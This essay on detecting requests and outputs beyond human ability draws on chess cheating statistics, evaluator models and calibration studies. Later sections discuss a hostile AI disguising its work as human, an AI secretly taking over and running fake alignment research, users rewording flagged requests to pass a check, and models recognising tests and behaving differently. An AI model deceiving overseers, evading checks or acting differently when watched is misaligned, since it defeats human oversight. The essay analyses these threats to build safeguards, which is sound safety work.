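Records from before capable AI avoid this problem. Old contests show how many people solved each problem, software archives show how quickly groups made progress, and decades without a proof are evidence that a theorem is hard to prove. But the archives seldom record failed attempts or hours worked, as METR found with NanoGPT. They also don't cover newer tools and fields. Many old problems are in models' training data, which makes them less useful for comparing people with models.

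### From baselines to a threshold

The earlier limit requires at least half of skilled programmers to succeed within eight hours. Suppose 20 programmers try a typical task without AI and 16 finish in time. If the true success rate were 60%, 16 or more would finish only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher and the task probably meets the limit.

A smaller trial needs a higher success rate. If five out of five programmers succeed, the true rate is probably above 55%, which is just enough. If four succeed, the result supports only a rate above 34%. Anyone who gives up counts as a failure, whatever the reason, because leaving them out would raise the apparent rate.

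Most requests will differ from the tasks that people have tried, so the user also needs a margin for error in the estimated time. Suppose the estimate may be wrong by a factor of 2, and the people who set the baseline may have been 2.3 times as fast as typical programmers. If both errors make the task look too easy, the true time could be 4.6 times the estimate, so only requests estimated at 1.7 hours or less are certain to stay within eight hours. If the errors are independent, they will rarely both be that large in the same direction. Combining them by summing the squares of their logarithms gives a factor of about 3, which raises the limit to 2.7 hours.

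The limit should also match the author the text describes. Completion times from a project's maintainers would be too optimistic for an author who is new to the code, while times from contractors leave a margin for an author described as a maintainer.

The success rate gives a rough figure for the odds rule if the text makes it plausible that somebody attempted the task. With prior odds of 1 in 10,000, a task that 60% of people complete carries a risk of about 0.02%. If ten such tasks are chained and independent, the natural probability that all of them succeed is 0.6%, and the risk rises to about 1.6%. A user who plans to feed each result into the next request should therefore require a higher success rate for each task. At 95%, the same chain would have a natural probability of 60%, which makes it as safe as one of the original tasks. However, confirming a 95% rate takes at least 59 attempts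 at each task without a failure.

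## Judging finished output: chess statistics and evaluator models

Trials with volunteers measure how hard a task is. Another check is to examine a predictor's finished output and estimate whether people could have produced it. Chess has the most developed check of this kind because tournament organisers need to catch players who copy moves from chess programs, known as engines. Engines play far better than any person, so moves that are too good for a player's rating suggest outside help.

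### Predicting how well an honest player would do

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, took up the problem in 2006, when Veselin Topalov accused Vladimir Kramnik of consulting an engine on trips to the bathroom during their world championship match. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Ken Regan ’81*, there was then no statistical test for computer help. Topalov's team claimed that in one game more than 80% of Kramnik's moves matched those of Rybka, then the best engine. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* reports that Regan confirmed the figure but showed that many of the matching moves were practically forced. Without them, Kramnik matched the engine at a normal rate.

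A fair test therefore has to predict how often an honest player would choose the engine's move in those positions. In Regan's method, an engine first values each possible move in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A model then turns these values and the player's rating into a probability for each move. As *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* explains, the model uses no other knowledge of chess.

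The probability of a weaker move is a power of the best move's probability. If a position has only two reasonable moves, their probabilities are *p* and *p*ᵏ, which add up to 1. When the weaker move is only slightly worse, *k* might be 2, which gives 62% and 38%. When it is a serious mistake, *k* might be 20, which gives 89% and 11%. The exponent depends on the difference in value between the moves and on two numbers that describe the player. Sensitivity reflects how well the player distinguishes moves of similar value, and consistency reflects how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. Regan calibrated both on millions of games.

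The model predicts the size of the player's errors as well as the number of matches. Suppose a player has a 60% chance of choosing the best move, a 30% chance of choosing one that loses 20 centipawns and a 10% chance of one that loses 100. The expected loss is 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 16 centipawns. Regan rescales these losses before comparing them with the player's actual errors.

### A worked example

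The result of the comparison is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the player beat the prediction. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) gives the formula for matches as

z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)),

where rᵢ is the predicted chance that the player chooses the engine's move in position *i*, and mᵢ is 1 if the player did so and 0 otherwise.

*Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* uses 250 moves from nine games as a typical sample. The predictions for such a sample might look like this:

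| Kind of position | Number | Chance of the engine's move | Expected matches | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly forced | 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 120 | 55% | 66.0 | 29.7 |
| Difficult | 80 | 35% | 28.0 | 18.2 |
| All | 250 | | 141.5 | 50.3 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 50.3, or about 7.1 matches. A player who matched the engine 155 times would have a z-score of 1.9, which is unremarkable. With 170 matches the z-score would be 4.0, which is about where officials flag a player. An honest player would exceed 4 about once in 32,000 samples.

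That is less convincing if officials test many players. Among 100,000 honest performances, about three would score above 4 by luck. If one performance in 10,000 involved cheating and the test caught half of those, nearly 40% of the flagged players would be innocent. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* therefore uses a moderately high score only to tell an arbiter whom to watch or to support other evidence, such as a witness. A score has to exceed 5, or perhaps 4.5, to count as evidence by itself. A quick screening stage comes before the full test. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) compares the screening index to the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, so 50 is normal and 65 would be three standard deviations high.

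FIDE, the international chess federation, uses Regan's system. Oxera's *Computer move?* notes that the large chess websites have not published their methods. Regan's system drew wide attention in 2022, after Hans Niemann beat the world champion Magnus Carlsen and some people suspected cheating. Regan told The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, that 71% of Niemann's moves matched the engine's. That was about ten points above the usual rate for a player of Carlsen's class, but the positions were easy and the model had predicted 69%. Regan added that the test could not check a rumour that somebody had leaked Carlsen's preparation. A leak would have let Niemann find good moves in advance without using an engine at the board, much as a leaked solution makes a hard task look easy.

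### Whole games and single moves

A player who copied every move in the example would have a z-score of about 15. Copying every move in a single 30-move game with the same mix of positions would still give a z-score of 5.3. The test is much weaker against a player who only occasionally uses an engine. The table below assumes that the player takes engine moves only in difficult positions and otherwise plays at the predicted level.

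| Engine moves per game | Average z-score after nine games | Games until the average reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | about 210 |
| 3 | 2.5 | about 24 |
| 6 | 5.0 | about 6 |

One engine move per game may be enough to win, because a single good decision can settle a close game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that occasional, well-timed help can have a disproportionate effect on results.

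If a manipulative author hides something in one step of a research plan, averaging quality over the whole plan can miss it, because fifty ordinary steps mask the one that matters. Averaging surprisal over a text has the same weakness.

The same statistics can also estimate a player's rating from the moves alone, but imprecisely. For one tournament, *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* estimates Anatoly Karpov's rating at 2625 ± 155 (officially 2705) and Mikhail Tal's at 2730 ± 185 (officially 2615). Pooling the moves of every player in the tournament reduced the margin to ± 50. If a whole tournament leaves a margin of more than 150 points for one player, a short output in a field without ratings can hardly reveal its author's level.

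### Models that predict human moves

Regan's model uses the engine's values to estimate how hard a move is to find, but people also overlook moves for other reasons. The Maia project, which began in 2020, trains engines to predict the moves that people of various ratings play. Its successor, Maia-2, covers the different ratings with a single model. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* describes how such models could support a cheating test that looks for systematic departures from what people at a player's level play, or from the player's own past games.

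A test like this can give more weight to engine moves that a human is unlikely to play. Suppose a cheat takes the engine's move 10% of the time and otherwise plays normally. If a human model gives the engine's move a probability of 2%, the cheat plays it with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 11.8%, which is 5.9 times as high. If the human model gives the engine's move 60%, the ratio is only 1.07. Each move that differs from the engine's has a ratio of 0.9. The cheat is then about 150 times as likely as an honest player to produce a game with three engine moves at 2%, 15 engine moves at 60% and 12 other moves. If one player in 10,000 cheats in this way, the probability that this player did is still only 1.5%.

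The calculation has the same form as the comparison between a human-only model and a mixed one, but here the human model predicts decisions instead of wording. It is also easier to defeat than it looks, because Maia's moves would pass as human.

### What other fields lack

Few fields meet the conditions that make the chess test work. Chess ratings summarise thousands of results on one scale, so Regan can say how a player rated 2600 normally plays. Programming contests have ratings too, but research plans and essays have no comparable scale.

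Chess also has a reference that is much stronger than the players it judges. For most other work, the best reference is a human expert, who may be weaker than the author of the output. This happened with TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each take a leading researcher about a day. The physicists who wrote it initially scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 90%. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that when they gave the model their own solutions to compare, it found subtle mistakes in them. After rechecking, they raised its score to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now uses the model to check one of his old papers every day, and it comments on nearly all of them.

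The number of comparable decisions also matters. A chess tournament provides hundreds of positions in which a player chose among known alternatives, but a proof gives only one result, success or failure. The z-score is misleading for a single event. If 1% of people can solve a problem and somebody solves it, the formula gives 9.9, even though that result had a 1% chance of happening. A proof contains many steps, but they depend on one another, and nobody has recorded how often people at each skill level would choose them.

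### What an evaluator model can judge

Without a rating scale or a stronger engine, the usual substitute is an evaluator model. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the basic version as a function

ŷ = J(x, C),

which takes an item *x* and some context *C*, such as a scoring guide, and returns a verdict ŷ. The item can be a request or an output. For outputs, an evaluator has the advantage that no person needs to read a text that might be manipulative.

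An evaluator can judge whether an output is correct, how good it is, or whether people could have produced it. Only the last judgment is about difficulty, and the other two are poor substitutes for it. People can answer school exercises correctly, and a very good essay may have been written by a very good human essayist. A model imitating an AI can also give a wrong answer. Almost all research on evaluators concerns correctness or quality, because developers need those judgments to compare and train models.

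An output that differs from everything people have written may not be beyond human level. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents a research area's literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 of their research proposals and compared these with the papers that the same community published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the proposals below the human papers, especially on expected chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. Because the unusual proposals were mostly weaker, a check that flagged unfamiliar ideas would have stopped bad work more often than superhuman work.

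### Possible designs

A developer could train a classifier on graded human work, such as contest entries with their scores, and use it to predict the grade of a new output. An output with a predicted grade near the top of the scale would deserve a closer look. The classifier would have seen no examples of superhuman work, so it might give a superhuman entry the highest grade, or a low grade because the entry resembles nothing that earned a high one.

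Human grades are also expensive. *JudgeLM* (2023), an early evaluator of chatbot answers, learned from 100,000 GPT-4 judgments that cost about $4,000, or four cents each. An expert who earned $50 an hour and needed 15 minutes per grade would cost $12.50 per grade, about 300 times as much. But a classifier that learns from a model's grades will repeat that model's mistakes about what people can do.

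A second design compares the output with human examples that experts have already ranked. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found drawbacks in the two simplest formats, scoring single answers and comparing answers in pairs. Single-answer scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs, so 100 outputs produce 4,950 pairs.

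A ranked list avoids most of these comparisons. The evaluator compares the output with the middle example, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on, which places it among 1,000 examples in about ten comparisons. If the output beats the best human example, the check flags it. But the placement is exact only if every comparison is right. An evaluator that is right 95% of the time gets all ten right in 60% of cases, and one that is right 77% of the time in only 7%. Repeating a comparison helps only if the evaluator does not make the same mistake each time.

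Hubinger and colleagues suggest filtering inputs with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell two kinds of item apart. For a difficulty check, the two kinds could be requests that people have fulfilled in trials and requests that they have not. The training data would be least reliable at the limit of human ability, because failed attempts rarely prove that a task is beyond people.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys evaluators that reach their verdicts through explicit checks, such as running a program or looking up a source. These checks make verdicts on correctness more reliable. They help less in judging difficulty, because running a program shows that it works but not how long a person would have needed to write it.

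Any evaluator needs a threshold, and the wording of its prompt alone can move that threshold a long way. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether research proposals were sound and compared their verdicts with those of experts. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were unsound, the model would catch about five of them with the standard prompt and reject no sound ones. With the aggressive prompt, it would catch about 56 but wrongly reject about 230 sound proposals. Users therefore have to measure an evaluator's misses and false alarms with the exact prompt they will use.

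### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often a model and an experienced researcher prefer the same AI safety research proposal. It is the most relevant test of whether models can judge the kind of work people would want from a predictor.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

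The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs. The lowest score was about 41%, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so greater general ability does not guarantee better judgment on this test.

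Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew each proposal's score at random from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The human figure applies only to clear cases. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before the discussions and the selection of confident judgments. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about which techniques would work or different views on how to weigh importance against feasibility. An evaluator trained on one expert's ordinary preferences would therefore learn many preferences that other experts reject.

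The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

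More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60% but did not help most other models. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples for shortcuts, such as identifying which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. Both might do better with more time. The test also covers only one narrow field and ten researchers. But the proposals came from Opus 4.6, which is older than several of the judges and which the judges had already surpassed in most other respects, so their poor results cannot be due to the proposals being too advanced for them.

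### When the judge is no better than the author

In the physics test, scoring against a human reference penalised correct answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a weaker judge can penalise correct answers so consistently that it reverses a ranking.

Suppose a judge grades two models on 100 yes-or-no questions, and its own answers are right on 80 and wrong on the other 20. Both models get the 80 right. On the other 20, model A gets five right and model B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge marks every correct answer to those 20 questions as wrong and every wrong answer as correct, so it scores A at 95 and B at 85. Every improvement beyond the judge's own knowledge lowers a model's score. An evaluator in this position would rate superhuman work as poor, and a check for outputs that are too good would miss it.

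An evaluator can be right about most outputs and still miss every one that is beyond human level. If 2% of outputs are beyond human level, an evaluator that passes everything is right 98% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that an evaluator with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to ten percentage points.

The standard remedy is to have experts label some of the outputs and use these labels to correct the judge. Suppose a judge marks 78% of 10,000 answers as correct, and on a sample that experts also mark, its figure is 12 points below theirs. The corrected estimate is 90%. This removes the bias on average, but the expert labels still determine how precise the estimate is. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of

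τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly. The factor is then at most 2, however many outputs the judge marks.

Suppose the model in the example is right 90% of the time, and the judge correctly marks 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Then ρ² is about 0.26 and τ about 1.35, so 743 expert labels with the judge's help are as good as 1,000 without it. In experiments on two benchmarks, the saving also stayed below a factor of two, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped slightly but did not remove the limit for stronger models.

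The result concerns estimates of a model's average score, so a weak evaluator may still be useful for flagging individual outputs. But developers must still pay experts to find out how well an evaluator works on a new predictor. The limit also assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by as much as a factor of twenty. Checking two proposed factors of RSA-2048 is an extreme example of easy judging, because it only requires multiplying them. But judging whether people could have produced an output is not obviously easier than the task itself.

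*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, using limits on the judge's error rates instead of treating its verdicts as true. Suppose an evaluator flags 10% of outputs. If it catches 80% of those beyond human level and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the true share beyond human level is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. If the catch rate is between 70% and 90% and the false alarm rate between 3% and 7%, the share lies between 3.6% and 10.4%. This estimate can help decide whether a set of requests is too ambitious as a whole, but it does not identify which outputs are beyond human level. Estimating even rough error rates also requires outputs that experts know to be beyond human level, and few exist.

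### A weaker evaluator or a copy of the predictor

A developer who wants an evaluator at the predictor's level can use a second copy of the predictor. The copy will follow any argument the predictor can write, but it is likely to repeat the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly estimates that a ten-year project takes a month, so will its copy. Dorner and colleagues also cite findings that models rate their own outputs more favourably than other models' outputs.

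In a recent trial, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had one of them, GPT-6 Astra, judge the resulting 135 papers. According to Inc. Russia, it found that 21 papers had no violations of scientific integrity, and 11 of those were its own. Human scientists agreed with all its verdicts on the direction of the research but with only about two-thirds of those on scientific quality. GPT-6 Astra may well have written the best papers, but bias towards its own work could also explain the result.

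When a copy of a pure predictor is given an output followed by the words "An expert reviewer's verdict:", it predicts the verdict that would follow in a world containing that text. If the output is persuasive, the most likely verdict is favourable, even if the copy would assign a high probability to the author being hostile when prompted differently.

A weaker model from another developer avoids some of these problems. It should have no bias towards the predictor's style, and it may be too weak to imitate a dangerous author well. But the output may be too hard for it to evaluate, and its errors may be less independent than they seem. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a more accurate classifier is usually right on nearly all the cases a less accurate one gets right. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges from different model families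 erred in the same directions. Models' difficulty ratings for exam questions also agreed more with one another than with students' results.

This limits what a second evaluator can add. Suppose that of 100 outputs beyond human level, the copy misses 20 and the weaker evaluator misses 40. If their errors are independent, only eight outputs get past both. If the weaker evaluator misses everything the copy misses, all 20 get past both and the second check adds nothing. Developers can measure how much the errors overlap only by testing both evaluators on the same labelled outputs.

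A weaker evaluator is more useful if it can abstain, passing an output only when it can check every step and flagging the rest for a person to split into smaller requests. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting judges abstain can distort comparisons between models, because judges may abstain more often on some models' work. That tendency helps a difficulty check, because an evaluator of roughly human ability should abstain more often as outputs get harder. The drawback is more false alarms on specialised but ordinary work, such as a routine proof in an unfamiliar notation. The rule also depends on the evaluator recognising when it has failed to follow a step, and the results on TASTE give little reason to assume that it will.

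## How far a check can be trusted when the predictor is very capable

An evaluator that passes only what it can follow will still pass a false argument if every step seems valid. The main argument against relying on checks of finished output starts from this weakness. A capable hostile AI would make its work look human, and a good predictor imitating it would do the same, so the checks would fail in the cases that matter most.

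### Work that looks human

The argument assumes that the hostile AI is capable. A predictor may also imitate a clumsy one, so a check that catches clumsy AIs has some value, but its success rate can be misleading. Suppose a check on outputs catches 95% of clumsy hostile AIs and 5% of careful ones. It catches 77% overall if four out of five of the hostile AIs that the predictor imitates are clumsy, but only 23% if a better predictor imitates careful ones four times out of five.

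A hostile AI also needs a reason to disguise its work for people who only read a prediction of that work. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that it might suspect it is in a simulation, or want influence in worlds where it does not exist. They imagine an AI that has secretly taken over and spends a thousand years getting people to do fake alignment research, because this takes few of its resources. They also assume the AI can foresee which parts of the prediction people will read, which would defeat spot checks.

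These motives are speculative, but the output may look human even without them. If a request is for a paper by a university team, the most likely continuation reads like one, whoever the predictor infers actually wrote it.

Output can look human in style and still be beyond human ability. Suppose the request is for a solution to a problem that nobody can solve. A hostile AI could supply a real solution, which would be too good for people to have found, or a false one that persuades its readers. People can write persuasive false solutions, so a difficulty check would correctly classify the false solution as something a person could have written, even though the request was beyond human level.

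An authorship check can likewise correctly identify a text's author as human and still fail to detect the danger. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a hostile superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants.

How well a predictor reproduces a disguise depends on its ability. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, sometimes mistook its own imitations of Reddit users for real users' comments. Detectors of AI-written text do not solve this problem, because they can recognise that the predictor produced the words, which the user already knows. The user needs to know whom the predictor was imitating, and the style that detectors pick up may be the same whether it was imitating a graduate student or a superintelligence.

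The sceptical argument therefore applies to checks that judge an output by its appearance, and gets stronger as predictors improve, but it does not apply to checks of whether an output is true. Multiplying two proposed factors gives the same result whoever wrote them. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only proofs that a machine can verify. They thought this was unlikely to be enough, because nobody knew how to verify most of the outputs people would want, and any verifier probably had weaknesses, especially if people also read the output. The Lean proofs of 2026 weaken the first objection for mathematics, but not for research plans.

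### Checking the request first

A request can be checked before the predictor has imitated anyone. The user wrote the request, so no hostile author has had a chance to make the task look easier than it is. A check based on records of what people can do also doesn't depend on the predictor's answers. These points are the best reply to the sceptical argument, and they favour checking requests over outputs.

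A check on the request is less trustworthy if the user has pasted in an earlier output, because the check may then rely on that output's description of the remaining work. Each step in a chain of requests therefore needs a difficulty estimate that people can make from the original task.

Users can also weaken the check by rewording a flagged request without making the task easier. If each wording of a task that is too hard has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven wordings passes is 52%. A flag should therefore apply to the task, and the user should have to split the task to remove the flag.

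Even a perfect difficulty check leaves the prior risk that a manipulative AI exists, however easy the request is.

### When the predictor notices more than the check

Checking something is often easier than producing it, as with the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to hold for text too, so a predictor may detect that a request is artificial even when neither the user nor the check can find anything wrong with it. The predictor may also be better than either of them at detecting that no human team could have done the work.

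The more invented details a request contains, the more likely the predictor is to detect at least one. Suppose a request contains 20, and the predictor has a 10% chance of detecting each, while the check has a 2% chance. The predictor then detects at least one 88% of the time, and the check 33% of the time. With five invented details, the figures are 41% and 10%.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest filtering requests with a second model, but this model would have to be as good as the predictor at telling real observations from invented ones. They also suggest leaving out details the user cannot fake, so that the predictor fills them in with its own best guess, though the omission may itself be suspicious if only those details are missing. An AI could write more convincing details, but the predictor might recognise the AI's writing and start imitating that AI.

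They also propose conditioning on a second model's classification of an observation. For example, instead of supplying a picture of a dog, which might contain errors, the user would condition on the second model having classified a picture as containing a dog.

Producing a text can also be easier than checking where it came from. Anyone can toss a coin 100 times and write down the results, but no reader can tell that list from the output of a good random number generator. Similarly, any office might make the request "Write a program that merges two customer databases". An artificial copy of that request contains the same words, so even a perfect predictor can't identify it from the text alone.

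The general limit depends on how much real and artificial requests differ. Let R(x) and F(x) be the probabilities of a text *x* among real and artificial requests, and define

d = ½ Σ |R(x) − F(x)|.

If half of all requests are artificial, even the best possible judge is right only (1 + *d*)/2 of the time, or 55% when *d* is 0.1. Short, ordinary requests should have a small *d*, which is another reason to split a project into plain tasks. Judging can also be the harder job when quality is uncertain. For example, researchers on TASTE often disagreed about which proposal was better.

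If the predictor recognises a request as artificial, it may just continue the text as a longer prompt rather than imitate a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to prevent the predictor from recognising prompts, and the other is to get a model that recognises them but still predicts what would follow if the text were real. They are sceptical of the first because checking text is often easier than producing it. They consider the second plausible, and developers have a commercial reason to pursue it, since a model that only extends prompts is useless. Today's chatbots answer requests that they could easily recognise as prompts, but that does not show which author they are imitating.

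### Confidence on hard tasks

Some checks ask the predictor a question, such as who wrote a text or how likely an event is. These checks require an honest answer, one that reports the probability the predictor actually uses. A pure predictor may misreport that probability without any intent to deceive, because it writes the answer it predicts the text would contain.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this, and base models do fairly well on ordinary questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, not just the wording. Post-training could damage this calibration, as could step-by-step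 reasoning, which made base models underconfident.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found a similar contrast in Llama 2. The base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This weakens any check in which a model reviews its own work.

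Calibration tends to get worse as tasks get harder. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 12 models with their accuracy on standard and hard tasks. All 12 shifted towards overconfidence on the hard tasks, by between 12 and 40 percentage points. The GPT model's stated confidence was about 11 points above its accuracy on standard tasks and 37 points above it on hard ones. The Claude model's was 2.5 points below its accuracy on standard tasks and about 20 points above it on hard ones.

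Calibration also depends on the type of question. In *BAS* (2026), large models had calibration errors near zero on multiple-choice medical questions, but every model's error was between 49% and 84% on open-ended factual questions. *DERELAB* (2026) examined chains of reasoning using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemma-4-31B scored close to 0 on easy chains of any length, but 0.20 on long, hard ones.

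Models are also poor at predicting which problems they will struggle with. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the hardest problems, but on the rest their ratings barely tracked their success. Irrelevant information hurt their performance most on problems they had rated as easy.

More capable models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, and two models beat the human tester, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

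People also become more overconfident as tasks get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can happen simply because confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. If both start at 90%, and accuracy falls to 30% while confidence falls only to 60%, the result is 30 points of overconfidence. A pure predictor with imperfect information about difficulty would probably have the same problem and tend to overestimate people's chances on the hardest requests. The size of the gap may differ, since these studies mostly asked chatbots about their own answers, not base models about what people can do.

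Good calibration would not be enough either. If 1% of requests are beyond human level, a predictor that gives every request a 1% chance of being beyond it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help identify which requests those are. Researchers also need known outcomes to measure calibration, and they have very few for work that nobody has done.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers estimate how often a check fails by testing it. The estimate is reliable only if the predictor treats test requests like real ones, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), states that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The accompanying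 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how well it can distinguish tests from real use. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability directly by giving 12 models transcripts drawn from 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asking which kind each was. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

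These scores depend on the questions and on the models answering honestly. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. The models also rated real Claude transcripts as more natural than those from other models, so they were partly responding to writing style.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal states of Olmo 3 base models already separated test prompts from ordinary ones before post-training, and did so better after supervised fine-tuning. Across six post-trained models, however, at least 93.9% of outputs showed no sign of test awareness, and the rank correlation between the internal signal and the written signs stayed below 0.19. Counting written mentions can therefore miss cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so.

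A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic combined readings of internal states with a judge's score. The readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

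A pure predictor would be able to recognise tests, because predicting a text involves inferring where it came from. It would have no wish to do well in them, but its output could still differ between tests and real use, because a text that resembles an exam has a different likely continuation from a real request. A check that misses 10% of hard requests in tests might therefore miss 30% in use, without any deception. Developers can reduce this difference by testing on real requests whose difficulty people have since measured.

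### Misses and false alarms

Suppose users submit 10,000 requests, of which 1%, or 100, are beyond human level. A check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- beyond human level: 90 flagged, 10 missed
- within human level: 495 flagged, 9,405 passed.

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct, but the check still lowers the share of requests beyond human level from 1% of all requests to about 0.1% of those it passes.

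The share of correct flags can also fall as a system gets safer. If better splitting reduces the requests beyond human level from 100 to 10, the check misses only one instead of ten, but fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. A team that judged the check by that share might switch it off when the rest of the system is working well.

Misses matter far more if a single bad output would be a disaster, as Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume. Suppose the check misses 10 of 100 requests beyond human level, and each miss has an independent 10% chance of leading the predictor to imitate a hostile AI. The chance of at least one such output is then 65%. To reduce it to 1%, the check would have to catch 99.9% of requests beyond human level. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 test requests known to be beyond human level, with no misses, and few such requests exist.

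False alarms take up people's time. If a person needs 15 minutes to review or split each flagged request, 585 flags take about 146 hours. A stricter threshold might catch 99% of the hard requests but wrongly flag 40% of the others. It would miss one hard request instead of ten, but its 4,059 flags would take about 1,015 hours to handle, or about 97 extra hours for each miss avoided. That time is well spent if a miss could be catastrophic, but not if people can repair the damage from a bad output in a day.

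If bad outputs are recoverable, developers can also learn from them. They can review a random sample of the requests that passed, find out how many were beyond human level, and adjust the threshold. Majority votes and checks on outputs become more useful too, since they no longer have to catch the first bad output. Under the worst-case assumption, developers can't learn this way and have to rely on tests they ran beforehand.

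### Combining checks

Two checks together can miss fewer requests than either alone. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. The table gives the results for the same 10,000 requests, with a false alarm rate of 5% for each check.

| Rule | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Flag if either check objects, independent errors | 1 | 965 | 9% |
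| Flag if either check objects, same misses but independent false alarms | 10 | 965 | 9% |
| Flag only if both object, independent errors | 19 | 25 | 77% |

Flagging a request when either check is positive suits cases where one miss would be a disaster. Requiring both to be positive saves reviewers' time but nearly doubles the misses, so it suits only work where mistakes can be corrected. If both checks miss the same requests, the second adds 470 false alarms and catches nothing new.

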